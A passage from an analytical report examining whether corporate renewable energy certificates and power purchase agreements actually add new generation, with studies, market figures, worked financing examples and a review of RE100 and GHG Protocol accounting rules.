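In *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), energy consultant Eric O'Shaughnessy (2025) argues that these models overestimate how many plants would be built without voluntary buyers. Real projects face planning disputes, queues for grid connections and cautious lenders. Less than 10% of the new off-site renewable capacity in the United States in 2023 opened without a long-term contract. If developers need a committed buyer, some cheap projects might not have gone ahead anyway.

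This is a good objection, but it is a much weaker defense of unbundled certificates than of long contracts. A company that buys last year's certificates from a broker does not commit to buying anything from a plant not yet built.

### How much of companies' progress depends on certificates?

Anders Bjørn and three colleagues estimated how much companies rely on certificates to report progress on climate change. Their 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change* covers 115 companies whose emission targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had approved. The SBTi is a partnership that checks whether such targets are consistent with the Paris Agreement. Between 2015 and 2019, certificates rose from 8% to 27% of the energy these companies purchased, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*.

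From 2015 to 2019, the companies' reported scope 2 emissions fell by 31% in total. The researchers put the fall at about 10% when they excluded the certificates. Certificates therefore accounted for two-thirds of the reported cut, as the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) also noted.

A 31% fall was consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, but a 10% fall was consistent only with staying below 2°C, a weaker goal that SBTi has since dropped. *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* (2022), a Bloomberg article that Gillenwater's institute republished, reported that of 77 certificate buyers that seemed to be on a 1.5°C path, only 38 may actually have been on one. Bjørn and colleagues also projected that if companies kept using certificates in the same way until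 their target dates, 42% of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would probably not reduce real emissions.

The study assumed, rather than tested, that certificates lead to no new generation, and worked out what this would mean for companies' reports. In an article about their results, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues explain that they relied on earlier research, which had found certificate prices too low and uncertain to affect investment. If each certificate had instead led to half a megawatt-hour of new renewable generation on an equally dirty grid, the companies could have claimed a cut of about 20%. Citing the 10% figure as proof that certificates don't work is therefore circular, because the figure depends on assuming that they don't.

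*Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025) does show how far companies' progress could fall if their certificates have no effect. It recalculates the emissions of 206 companies under possible limits on the location and age of plants and on the type of contract. As the title indicates, up to half of the companies could be behind on their targets under such limits.

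Some large buyers have accepted the criticism. JPMorgan Chase said it wanted 70% of its renewable power to come from long-term contracts or its own sites by 2025, up from about 20% in 2021. Cisco, which bought nearly a million American certificates in 2020, also said it preferred long-term contracts that added capacity.

More recent figures show a smaller gap between the two accounting methods, though they cover different companies. The Conference Board, an American business research group, reported in *Emission Impossible* (2026) that S&P 500 companies' median location-based scope 2 emissions fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025, while their median market-based emissions fell by about 59%. Certificates can't directly explain the 39% fall, which probably reflects cleaner grids, more efficient buildings and changes in the sites companies operate.

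The market-based figure also includes PPAs, some of which may have helped to build plants, so the 20-point difference isn't a measure of empty certificates alone. The two medians may also come from different companies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a typical company's reliance on contracts. The gap is total at some companies, including Nvidia and T-Mobile, which both reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based emissions.

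The market-based method, which allows zeros like these, was already in dispute. *Creative accounting* (Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui, 2018) argued that the method is neither accurate nor useful for making decisions, and that it will probably lead companies to put their efforts in the wrong place. The company in the earlier example, which used 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and had location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes, could report zero market-based emissions by spending $200,000 on certificates at $2 each, or $5 for each tonne it no longer has to report. If it then cut its electricity use by a tenth, it would save on its power bill and, unlike when it bought certificates, certainly reduce demand on the grid, but the method would give it no credit because its market-based emissions were already zero.

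Matthew Brander, a professor of carbon accounting at Edinburgh, also thinks the method's definition is misleading, because it refers to electricity that a company buys under contract. Brander (2026) points out in *Responses to GHG Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation* that a company can contract to buy power from a coal plant and separately buy certificates from a wind farm, and its market-based figure will reflect only the certificates. This objection would hold even if certificates did get wind farms built, because the method would still describe a company's certificates as its power supply.

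### The case for certificates

O'Shaughnessy has made the most detailed case that voluntary buyers affect what developers build. He estimates that American renewable projects earned $2.7 billion to $4.9 billion from voluntary certificates in the decade to 2023, raising the revenue of the projects that sold them by 8% to 14%. The median developer's annual return was only about 2%, so he thinks it implausible that this much money made no difference.

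To estimate the effect, he used the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which developers increase what they build when their revenue rises by 1%. He assumed that it was between 2 and 3. The low and high ends of his range are therefore roughly

8% × 2 = 16%

14% × 3 = 42%

He reports 17% to 43%, presumably because he used unrounded inputs. This is the share of renewable deployment outside state mandates that certificates "drove", equal to 7% to 18% of all US renewable deployment over the decade.

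The result depends heavily on the elasticity, and Brander (2025) found its source weak. O'Shaughnessy based it on a single 2011 working paper, apparently not peer-reviewed, about certificates that utilities bought to meet state quotas. A utility that must meet a quota is a more dependable customer than a company that can stop buying next year, so developers probably respond less to voluntary demand. They may also respond less now than in 2011, because new plants face longer waits for grid connections.

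Brander's more serious objection is that O'Shaughnessy assumed what he needed to show. The EPA report's method requires that "market inputs must result in market outputs", so the report could not have found that certificates had no effect. O'Shaughnessy acknowledges part of this, saying that his figures do not estimate how many plants developers would have built without voluntary buyers, and that other sources of money could have paid for some of the same projects. His estimate also appears to include certificates sold as part of long-term contracts, so it doesn't show whether unbundled certificates lead to new generation.

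Even on O'Shaughnessy's assumptions, the effect was smaller for most of the decade. Until 2020, certificates were worth only about 2% to 5% of a project's power revenue, and the same arithmetic would give an effect of 4% to 15%. His higher figures depend on the higher certificate prices after 2020.

Interviews with the industry conflict, so they don't settle the question. The investors who spoke to Gillenwater ignored certificates they had no contract to sell. *Impact of Voluntary Demand for Renewable Energy*, from the Center for Resource Solutions, reports that O'Shaughnessy's more recent research found that developers see certificates as important. Both findings may be right, since certificates were worth more by the time of the later research, and a developer can value the income even when a lender won't lend against it. Developers sell certificates and the Center for Resource Solutions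 runs Green-e, so both also have an obvious reason to speak well of certificates.

Defenders can also argue that today's low prices needn't last. If enough companies buy certificates, the surplus will run out, prices will rise, and new plants will become worth building. Prices have risen sharply at times:

| Certificate | Period | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| US, national market | Most of the 2010s | $0.50 to $1.50 |
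| US, national market | 2022, at its highest | Above $4 |
| US, voluntary market | 2025 | Above $2 |
| UK | Before 2019 | About £0.20 |
| UK | 2023 estimates | £4 to £7 |
| European guarantee of origin | End of 2025 | About €0.20 |
| European guarantee of origin | Early 2026 | Above €1 |

O'Shaughnessy provides the American prices up to 2022, and Langer and Brander cite the British ones. The prices for 2025 and 2026 come from S&P Global's *Clean energy procurement held up in 2025 with more diversified approaches* (2026).

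Either the British prices or the American peak would cover the $3 gap in the illustrative wind project if a buyer guaranteed that price for the plant's whole life. But the American price soon fell, and O'Shaughnessy suggests a reason it may be hard to keep high. Many companies have a fixed budget for certificates, so when prices rose, some probably switched to cheaper ones from earlier years or from large hydropower plants.

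Growing demand has not reliably raised prices either. European demand for guarantees of origin grew by 6% in 2025 to 860 terawatt-hours, yet at the end of the year 2025 certificates were selling for about €0.20 each. At that price the company in the earlier example could cover its 100,000 megawatt-hours for €20,000. The American voluntary market grew by 17% to 380 terawatt-hours while prices held steady above $2. That is close to the $2.10 that Gillenwater and colleagues used more than a decade earlier, and worth less after inflation. In Singapore, prices collapsed as companies became more interested in buying certificates together with power.

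The European price then rose at least fivefold within a few months. The rise supports the claim that scarcity can raise prices, but it also helps explain why lenders are reluctant to count income from certificates. A developer deciding in December 2025 whether to build a plant that would run until the 2050s had no good way to know whether its certificates would be worth 20 cents or several euros.

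A more modest defence, which O'Shaughnessy accepts, is that a certificate establishes who can claim renewable power but does not guarantee new plants. On this view, a price of 20 cents is not a problem, because the certificate is only a receipt. This answers the charge that certificates are fraudulent, but it gives up the claim that they increase supply. Yet Gillenwater and colleagues found that marketers at least implied to customers that their purchases would create new renewable generation, and O'Shaughnessy acknowledges that some corporate buyers make similar claims in public.

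RECS, a trade body for the certificate industry, wrote in *Debate over Scope 2 emissions accounting* (2023) that critics seem to doubt whether anyone could convincingly demonstrate the impact of market mechanisms. It is hard to do. O'Shaughnessy thinks statistical studies of real markets may not be feasible, although Brander points out that some researchers have attempted them in Europe. But this difficulty doesn't help the industry's case, because a company that tells its customers it has added renewable power to the grid needs some evidence that it has.

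Certificates also serve companies that are too small for a PPA, which typically lasts 10 to 20 years. For most small and medium-sized companies, they remain one of the main ways to lower reported scope 2 emissions, according to Latitude Media's *One way to fix the broken RECs market*. A firm that uses 5,000 megawatt-hours a year can buy enough certificates to cover that use for about $10,000 at the American price. The low price makes a renewable claim affordable but doesn't make the purchase more likely to lead to a new plant.

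Small buyers could have more effect if they or their broker signed longer contracts. A developer can sell unbundled certificates under a long contract before building a plant, even if someone else buys the power, and this is how the illustrative project gets built at $5. O'Shaughnessy could not find data on how many such contracts exist. According to Latitude Media, most certificates in 2024 were in the voluntary spot market, where companies buy them a year at a time.

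## Do power purchase agreements build plants that would not otherwise exist?

A long-term power purchase agreement (PPA) commits a buyer to keep paying a developer, which the yearly certificate market does not. Some plants need that commitment to get a loan. It is much harder to show that the buyer had to be a company with a climate pledge, or that the grid ended up with more renewable power as a result. The best statistical evidence, from the United States, supports an effect more for solar power than for wind.

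### How a contract gets a plant built

Wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and little to run, so most of the cost of their power comes from financing construction. Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because the plant has to pay them first, and shareholders get whatever is left. Developers therefore like to borrow as much as they can, and lenders limit the loan based on what the plant would earn if power prices were low.

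In an illustrative example that ignores operating costs, a 100-megawatt solar farm costs $110 million, generates 219,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year and lasts 25 years. The developer expects to sell power at $45 per MWh on average, but the price could stay at $25 for years. The lender wants the plant's income to be at least 1.5 times its loan payments.

| | Contract at $45 | No contract |
|---|---|---|
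| Price the lender counts on | $45 | $25 |
| Yearly income at that price | $9.9 million | $5.5 million |
| Largest yearly loan payment | $6.6 million | $3.7 million |
| Size of a 20-year loan | $82 million at 5% | $42 million at 6% |
| Return shareholders want on the rest | 9% | 11% |
| Average cost of capital | About 6% | About 9% |
| Capital cost per MWh | $39 | $51 |

The last row spreads the construction cost over 25 equal yearly payments. At a cost of capital r, each payment is

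$110 million × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−25)

which comes to $8.6 million at 6% and $11.2 million at 9%. Dividing by 219,000 MWh gives $39 and $51. At an expected price of $45, the developer builds only the contracted plant, although both versions have the same panels and expect the same average price.

The buyer doesn't have to pay more than the expected market price. A company could sign at $42 per MWh, expect to save $3 against the market, and still get the plant built. But this only works if the expected market price falls between the two costs. If the developer expected $55, it would build with or without a contract, and if it expected $35, a contract at that price wouldn't be enough. Operating costs, at the $10.50 per kilowatt a year assumed in CEBA's *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025), would add about $5 per MWh, leaving the contracted plant only just worth building.

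Research on finance supports the mechanism. Gohdes and Simshauser (2023), in *Renewable entry costs, project finance and the role of revenue quality*, found that Australian wind and solar projects typically got loans on good terms only with a long PPA from a buyer with a strong credit rating. Darmouni, Lehner and Sastry (2026), in *Financing Investment in Electricity*, used a model to explain why such contracts matter more for renewables than for fossil fuels. A wind farm has almost no fuel costs, so fixing the price of its electricity removes much of the uncertainty about its profit, whereas a gas plant with a fixed selling price still faces changing gas prices.

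In Darmouni and colleagues' model, PPAs also make renewable investment more sensitive to the wider economy, presumably because a developer that has fixed its selling price can't raise it when interest rates or construction costs jump. They use the model to explain why renewable investment slowed after the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

CEBA tried to measure how much protection a contract gives by simulating ten years of income for 251 operating wind and solar farms in Texas, the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. It set the price of each virtual PPA so that payments between the buyer and the plant cancelled out over the contract's life, which meant any benefit came from steadier rather than higher income. A plant counted as distressed if its income over two years fell short of its loan payments. These contracts cut the number of distressed plants by 80% in Texas and 90% in the other two markets,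 according to Power Technology. Agreements to buy certificates at $2.74 helped less, though in Texas they cut the share of distressed plants from 38% to 18%, Utility Dive reported.

Developers had already built every farm in this sample, so the study can't show how many they would have abandoned without a buyer. It also appears to size all the loans by the same rule. A real lender would offer less to a plant without a contract, as in the table. A plant with a smaller loan is less likely to miss a payment, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often uncontracted plants would miss payments.

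A virtual PPA also doesn't always fix a plant's income. Many contracts use the price at a regional trading hub, while the plant sells at the price on its own part of the grid. Suppose the contract price is $40, the hub price is $38 and the local price is $25. The plant earns $25 from the market, and the buyer pays the $2 difference between the contract and hub prices, for a total of $27. CEBA acknowledges in its study that these contracts are a poor hedge for plants where hub and local prices differ widely.

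### Why a signed contract may add nothing

Even if a solar farm needs a contract, the company that signs it adds nothing if a utility would have signed a month later. Few new American plants are built without a long-term contract, which shows that developers want committed buyers, but those buyers can be utilities. O'Shaughnessy doubts that utilities could have replaced companies at the same pace and scale, and points out that companies are often more willing than utilities to accept terms that investors like. His argument is plausible for the market as a whole, but less convincing for a project with a good site and a grid connection already arranged, which could attract several bidders.

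Subsidies can make the contract unnecessary. If the government paid 30% of the solar farm's construction cost, capital would cost about $36 per MWh without a contract, so the developer would build anyway at a market price of $45. The company's contract would only make the owner's income safer. Under a state quota, a utility that must buy a set amount of renewable power will pay for a plant somewhere, so a company adds to the total only if it keeps its certificates and the utility has to get certificates from other plants.

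In some regions, construction can be limited by grid connections or planning permission rather than finance. If the grid can connect 2 gigawatts of new plants a year and developers have 5 gigawatts ready, another contract may change which plants connect first, but the total stays at 2 gigawatts a year until someone builds more lines. S&P Global reported that average US solar PPA prices rose by 30% in 2025, amid long queues for grid connections, rising costs and changes in the law. If companies are competing for a fixed number of sites, more demand will mainly raise the price, though higher prices may eventually bring in more projects.

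A new plant can also displace another by lowering the price of power. Solar farms in the same region all generate at midday, so each new one reduces what the others can charge. If developers in a region expect solar power to sell for $52, an uncontracted solar farm that needs $51 is just worth building. But if a company's contract leads to a different farm nearby, and the expected price falls to $50, the first developer gives up. The contract caused a plant to be built, but the region has no more solar power than it would have had without the contract.

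A power purchase agreement usually adds some new capacity, but less than the full size of the plant. If there was an even chance that another buyer would have signed for a 100-megawatt plant, the contract added 50 megawatts on average. If a fifth of that 50 displaced other projects, the net addition was 40. Claiming all 100 megawatts would be an exaggeration, as would saying that the contract did nothing.

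### The evidence from American counties

*Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) tested whether places with more PPAs ended up with more renewable capacity. Two of the four researchers, Michael Gillenwater and Matthew Brander, are leading critics of unbundled certificates, so they had no obvious motive to favor corporate buyers. The software company Salesforce funded the research through an unrestricted grant to Gillenwater's institute.

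They assembled data on more than 5,000 PPAs and 2,313 counties in the mainland United States from 1990 to 2021. Their model was, in simplified form,

renewable capacity = β × contracted capacity + county effect + year effect + controls

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as how windy they are. The year effect removes nationwide changes, such as changes in federal tax credits. The controls include local income, population density, gas prices and the strictness of state renewable quotas. The coefficient β is the number of megawatts of renewable capacity associated with each megawatt under contract.

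| Who signed the PPA | All renewables | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, universities and public bodies | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Utilities | 1.39 | 2.29 | 0.92 |
| Utilities and others together | 1.35 | 1.89 | 0.91 |

Backstrom and colleagues compare these numbers with 1, because a contracted 100-megawatt plant adds 100 megawatts to its county's total. All three solar figures are reliably above 1, and none of the wind figures differs reliably from 1. A county with 100 megawatts of solar contracts from companies and other non-utility buyers therefore had about 58 megawatts of solar beyond the contracted plants. One possible explanation is that the contracts made later projects easier, either because they helped bring in power lines or because developers learned how to get through local procedures.

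Another possibility is that something else attracted both kinds of project. A new power line, for example, would encourage developers to build both contracted and uncontracted solar farms in the same county. The county effect can't account for this because it only captures conditions that stay the same over time. The extra capacity was also concentrated in sunnier counties, where developers would most want to build anyway. In the sunnier half of counties, each megawatt of non-utility solar contracts went with 1.60 megawatts of capacity. In the other half, the figure was 1.23, which was not clearly different from 1.

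The wind result is even harder to interpret. Backstrom and colleagues conclude that wind PPAs are less likely to have led to additional capacity. But the contracts in their data are all for completed plants, so we would expect a coefficient of 1 whether every wind farm depended on its contract or none did. The result gives no sign of extra growth around the contracted farms, but it doesn't show whether those farms needed their contracts.

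The method also can't detect when a contract moved a plant from one county to another. The county that gained the plant shows growth, while the county that lost it joins the comparison group and makes that growth look larger. The researchers had no data on projects that failed to find funding, which would show most directly whether a contract was decisive. They caution that their results don't show that any particular plant or megawatt was additional.

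State quotas complicate the comparison further. Solar capacity grew most in counties that had both a PPA and a state quota, which suggests the two reinforced each other. Wind capacity in counties with PPAs grew about equally with or without a quota, so a wind PPA may sometimes substitute for a quota. *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on policy, discusses when contracts might replace quotas or add to them.

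This is still better evidence than researchers have for unbundled certificates. Non-utility contracts, taken together, probably increased solar capacity in the United States, though by an unknown amount. The evidence does not cover Europe, or Asia, where most of RE100's newest members are based. It ends in 2021, before technology companies began signing large contracts with nuclear plants.

### How much companies have signed

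American companies have announced over 143 gigawatts of clean-energy deals since 2014, including more than 13 gigawatts in the first three months of 2026, according to CEBA's *2026 State of the Market report finds resilient demand and innovation* (2026). Through 2025, the plants behind these deals accounted for at least 4% of the country's electricity generation.

The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, so 4% is roughly 175 terawatt-hours. If all 130 gigawatts were running at 30% of capacity, a rough figure for a mix of wind and solar, they would generate about 340 terawatt-hours. CEBA gives its 4% as a minimum, but much of the difference probably comes from plants that developers haven't finished, some of which may never open.

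Neither figure measures additional generation. According to CEBA's 2025 study, the deals companies signed from 2014 to 2024 represent 41% of the clean-energy capacity added to the American grid over the decade. This percentage compares announced deals with completed plants, and it counts a wind farm that three utilities also wanted the same as one with no other buyer.

O'Shaughnessy estimates that voluntary buyers caused 7% to 25% of American renewable deployment from 2014 to 2023, accounting for long contracts and public commitments as well as certificate income. Even the top of that range is far below 41%. But his method assumes that voluntary buyers affect what developers build, so the bottom of the range isn't evidence that they had any effect.

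Market analysts don't agree on how much companies signed in 2025, or even on whether the American market grew:

| Who counted | Area | Deals in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBA | United States | 27.3 GW | Up 12% |
| BloombergNEF | United States | 29.5 GW | A record |
| S&P Global | North America | 24 GW | Down 21% |
| BloombergNEF | World | 55.9 GW | Down 10% |
| S&P Global | World | 66 GW | Down 21% |

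CEBA's figures come from *2025 Marks Another Record Year for US Corporate Clean Energy Procurement* (2026), and BloombergNEF's come from *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026). BloombergNEF counts off-site deals that companies disclose publicly or report to it. The three organisations evidently include different deals or date them differently. Anyone using one of these series as evidence that corporate demand is rising or falling should check it against the others.

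### New plants and old reactors

These totals can include both unbuilt solar farms and reactors that have been running for forty years. PV Tech's *US companies bought record amount of clean energy in 2025* (2026) reports that solar featured in over 70% of the new American capacity announced in 2025, while companies signed for just over 5 gigawatts of nuclear power.

Whether a contract adds generation depends on whether a new solar farm would have been built without it, or whether an existing reactor would have closed. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 1,121 megawatts from the Clinton reactor in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027, according to *Corporate PPA Trends in the Global Market 2025/26* (2025), a review by the law firm Bird & Bird. At 90% of capacity, this is almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, as much as 40 of the illustrative solar farms would generate.

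Meta's contract preserves Clinton's generation only from the date when the reactor would otherwise have closed. There is a reasonable case that this would have been 2027. Clinton's owner planned to shut it in 2017 because it was losing money, until Illinois introduced a subsidy that lasts until 2027. But electricity demand and prices have since risen, and another buyer or a new subsidy might have kept it open. If it would have run for another 20 years anyway, the contract preserves no generation. If the contract does extend the reactor's life, it can have a far larger effect than a contract for a new solar farm.

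Amazon's contract with Talen Energy, also in Bird & Bird's review, covers 1,920 megawatts of nuclear power for data centres in Pennsylvania until 2042. The power comes from a plant that was already operating, so the contract adds none unless Talen would otherwise have closed the plant or reduced its output. Other power stations, some of them burning gas, have to replace the electricity that the data centres take from other customers. The new demand causes the emissions from those gas plants, and a contract for existing output does not offset them.

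Contracts for unproven technology are at the other extreme. In 2025 one company signed for 200 megawatts from a fusion plant, the largest such deal so far by CEBA's count. Few other buyers would take that risk, so the contract probably makes a difference to the developer. But nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant, and this one may never produce a megawatt-hour. Adding 200 megawatts each from fusion, solar and an old reactor gives a total of 600 megawatts, which is a poor measure of the contracts' effect on the supply of clean power.

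### Who signs the contracts

Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of the world's corporate clean-power PPAs by volume in 2025. Their share was higher in the United States, where S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026), counting only renewables, attributes 16.8 of 20.4 gigawatts to them, or about 80%.

Smaller buyers have been leaving the market. CEBA found that the number of American participants fell by 40% in 2025, and that fewer companies signed their first deal than in any year since 2016. BloombergNEF's count of American buyers fell by 51% to 33. In pv magazine's *Corporate PPA deals down 10% in 2025 as AI demand plugs gaps* (2026), BloombergNEF analyst Nayel Brihi said that uncertain policy, negative power prices in some regions and doubts about future carbon accounting rules contributed to the global decline in volume.

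CEBA describes the American market as consolidating among "well-resourced and sophisticated buyers in a landscape of constrained supply". If supply is constrained, some large companies may have displaced smaller buyers from the same sites. Total contract volume could then grow while each new deal led to less new construction. But large technology companies have very strong credit, so their contracts may get projects built that a bank wouldn't finance with a weaker buyer. The market figures can't separate these two effects.

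Google, through its parent company Alphabet, and Microsoft belong to RE100. Meta left in July 2026, and Amazon is not a member. Meta and Amazon together signed 20.4 gigawatts in 2025. The four companies' 49% share of the world's volume comes to about 27.4 gigawatts, so Google and Microsoft must have signed about 7. The two current members therefore accounted for roughly an eighth of the world's volume, and Meta and Amazon for more than a third.

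Amazon bought on this scale without joining RE100, so its contracts can't be credited to a member's pledge. Meta was still a member when it signed its 2025 deals, but its clean-energy goal hasn't changed, which suggests that it had its own reasons to buy. Nobody knows what Google and Microsoft would have signed without the pledge. RE100 might have influenced all four by making such contracts normal for large companies, but the volumes they bought don't show whether it did. Meta and Amazon's combined total also includes 4.7 gigawatts of nuclear power, which wouldn't count towards the pledge.

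### Buying together

In theory, smaller organisations could get the same benefits as a technology company by sharing a contract. In 2016 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston Medical Center and Post Office Square Redevelopment Corporation, which owns a park and garage in central Boston, agreed to buy the output of a new 60-megawatt solar farm in North Carolina for 25 years. MIT took 73% of the output, the hospital 26% and the garage owner 1%.

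One per cent of that farm is 0.6 megawatts, far too little to interest the developer of a large plant. By joining MIT, the garage owner got a share of a long contract signed before construction, when it could still affect whether the farm was built. *Paths to Scalable Carbon Neutrality for MIT* (2019) explains that a developer can use a creditworthy customer's PPA to get a construction loan. MIT provided most of that credit, so the deal was more like a large buyer bringing along two smaller ones than a partnership of equals. As with any PPA, whether the deal added 60 megawatts to the grid depends partly on whether another buyer would have taken the farm's output.

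Such deals need either a large buyer like MIT or many small ones. BloombergNEF counted 712 corporate PPAs in 2025, with an average size of about 79 megawatts. A firm that uses 5,000 MWh a year needs about 2.3 megawatts of solar capacity, so it would take almost 35 such firms to fill an average contract. Each would need lawyers and approval from its board, and the developer might lose the site or its place in the grid queue while they negotiated.

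Credit is another obstacle. Some companies can't meet the financial requirements for a virtual PPA, according to CEBA's study, and combining several of them doesn't produce one reliable buyer. If a firm in the group fails after six years, either the others must take over its share or the developer must sell that power at the market price. The other firms have little reason to guarantee an unrelated company's payments for two decades, but without that guarantee a lender will discount the project's expected income.

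A long contract is also much riskier for a small firm than buying certificates. If the market price fell to $10 per MWh below the contract price, the firm using 5,000 MWh would owe the plant $50,000 a year. Certificates would cost it about $10,000, and it could stop buying them at any time. RE100 would accept either purchase if it met the technical criteria, so a small firm that only wants to report 100% renewable electricity has little reason to join a shared PPA.

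## Which accounting rules would tie a renewable claim to a change in supply?

Different accounting rules could give companies a reason to choose purchases that are more likely to get a plant built. RE100 tightened its criteria in 2022 and again in 2025, and GHG Protocol, which writes the scope 2 rules, has proposed much larger changes. All of these rules use proxies for additionality that are easier to check, such as a plant's age, its location or the hour when it generated electricity.

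### How RE100 has tightened its criteria

RE100 requires members to buy in the market where they use the electricity, so a company can't cover a factory in South Korea with certificates from wherever they cost least. RE100 (2022) proposed narrowing its European market to members of the Association of Issuing Bodies (AIB), which links national certificate registries. The rule it adopted covers countries that belong to both the EU single market and the AIB, according to Greenfact (2022), and applies to contracts that began operating in 2024 or later. These market boundaries are still a loose test of whether power could reach the buyer. A French certificate can cover a German factory even when the power lines between the two countries are full, and a Texas certificate can cover a shop in Ohio.

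RE100 adopted its 15-year age limit in the same year. The limit targets certificates from plants, such as old Norwegian dams, that would have kept running anyway. But RE100 exempts power that a company generates itself, buys on site or receives over a private line. It also exempts passive procurement, contracts that began operating before 2024, and contracts for a specific plant where the company was the original buyer. The 15% allowance for old plants would also let a company using 100,000 MWh a year take 15,000 MWh from a dam built in 1950.

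The exemption for original buyers makes sense, because a company that helped finance a plant shouldn't lose credit for it in year 16. In a 2024 consultation, some respondents asked RE100 to extend the exemption to buyers whose contracts start up to three years after the plant opens, since developers may want to sell at high market prices first. RE100 (2025) allowed a delay of no more than 12 months, and only if regulation causes it. It argued that if a developer chooses to run a plant without a corporate buyer at first, the later contract can't have been critical to financing it.

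RE100's rule on original buyers is the closest it comes to testing additionality, but the rule depends on when the contract starts rather than when the company signed it. A company might sign a contract before construction to buy power from the project's third year of operation. A lender could count that income when deciding whether to finance the project, yet RE100 would not treat the company as the original buyer.

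From the 2027 reporting cycle, RE100 will stop accepting electricity from plants that burn biomass alongside coal. Until then, if biomass provides a tenth of a coal plant's output, a member can claim that tenth as renewable, even if the member's money helps keep the plant open. RE100's *Co-firing Q&As* argues that co-firing prolongs demand for coal and diverts money from other renewables.

The ban will affect few purchases. Biomass of all kinds supplied at most about 9 of the 230 terawatt-hours of purchases in members' 2023 reporting, and RE100 doesn't know how much of it came from plants that also burned coal. Members who responded to the consultation favoured limits on co-firing by 17 to 8, but most of the supporters already bought no biomass power. RE100 will still accept biomass burned with natural gas, because it feared that a wider ban would hold back renewable fuels.

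Also from 2027, members' PPAs and supplier contracts for grid power must come with cancelled certificates in any market where a certificate system is in common use. This prevents a supplier from selling one customer a "renewable" contract and selling the certificates to someone else. Up to 18% of the purchases in members' 2023 reports had no certificates, although RE100 thinks most of these were reporting errors. Members opposed the requirement by 15 to 11, while every consultant and supplier that took a side supported it. RE100 adopted it anyway, two years later than it had planned.

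A cancelled certificate protects the buyer's exclusive claim but doesn't show that the purchase added generation. Requiring certificates could even exclude purchases that did. One respondent described companies buying power from rooftop panels in under-served communities, where the panels lack the metering needed for certificates. RE100 replied that a claim without metering and tracking isn't credible. Requiring both is a reasonable way to decide who owns a megawatt-hour, but some of those panels may depend on the company's money far more than a large wind farm does.

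In 2026, RE100 also began asking members how long their supply contracts last. Contract length affects how much a developer can borrow, so it may be a better guide to additionality than a certificate. But answering is optional, and RE100 sets no minimum length.

### What a plant's age can show

A newer plant is more likely than an older one to have been built because of its current buyer, but many newer plants would have been built anyway. Suppose a wind farm opened in 2014 on a site so windy that its owner expected a good profit from power sales alone. A company that first buys the farm's certificates in 2026 meets the age limit, even though the farm had already been open for 12 years and the purchase could not have affected the decision to build it.

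Old plants can also produce additional power. Brookfield, a renewable-energy company, is modernising the nearly 100-year-old Hawks Nest hydroelectric plant in West Virginia, and Microsoft has signed a long-term contract for the output. If the modernisation depends on that contract, the extra output is additional, although the plant's existing output may not be.

An age limit could still increase supply by making eligible certificates scarce. Suppose young plants in a market produce 40 million certificates a year, old plants produce 60 million, and companies want 60 million in total. If only RE100 members follow the limit, and they want 20 million, another 20 million certificates from young plants are left over. Other buyers can also use certificates from old plants, so the price barely moves and nobody builds new plants. If every buyer followed the limit, they would want 60 million certificates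 from young plants, which produce only 40 million. The price would rise, and some developers might build more plants if they expected it to stay high.

RE100 covers too small a part of most markets to create that kind of scarcity by itself. The GHG Protocol's rules apply to far more buyers, so a similar limit in those rules could have a larger effect.

### A data centre that runs on solar power

Even if a plant is new and wouldn't exist without the buyer, annual matching can count its power against consumption at a completely different time. Take an illustrative data centre that uses a constant 100 megawatts (MW). Its owner buys all the power from a 400 MW solar farm, which on average generates 25% of what it could at full output. Over a year, the farm generates 876,000 MWh and the data centre uses 876,000 MWh. If the sun delivers for ten hours a day, an average day looks like this:

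| | Ten sunny hours | Fourteen dark hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's use | 1,000 MWh | 1,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Solar generation | 2,400 MWh | 0 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Difference | 1,400 MWh too much | 1,400 MWh too little | 0 MWh |

The company can report 100% renewable electricity under annual matching. Under hourly matching, it could claim only the 1,000 MWh that the farm supplied while the data centre was using power, or about 42%.

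Whether the mismatch adds emissions depends on what the midday surplus replaces. If gas plants supply all the power at night and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, the data centre's 1,400 MWh of night-time use causes 560 tonnes of emissions. If the midday surplus lets similar gas plants generate 1,400 MWh less, it avoids the same amount. But if the region already has plenty of solar power, the surplus may only replace output from other solar farms, in which case the 560 tonnes remain.

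Hourly matching would make the company cover its night-time use by paying for batteries or a source that runs after dark. Emissions matching, also called impact accounting, lets it cut emissions elsewhere. Even if gas supplied the data centre at all hours, its electricity use would cause about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year. A wind farm in a region that relies on coal might avoid 0.8 tonnes per MWh, so the company could offset those emissions by buying about 438,000 MWh, half of what it uses. This would help the climate if the wind farm needed the company's money, but the calculation doesn't test whether it did.

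### Microsoft's 2025 figures

Microsoft matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable power in 2025, but its reported emissions rose by more than 26%. Its electricity use grew by more than 24% to 37 terawatt-hours, over twice the 2022 level, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). About half of the 40 gigawatts of clean power it has under contract is not yet operating.

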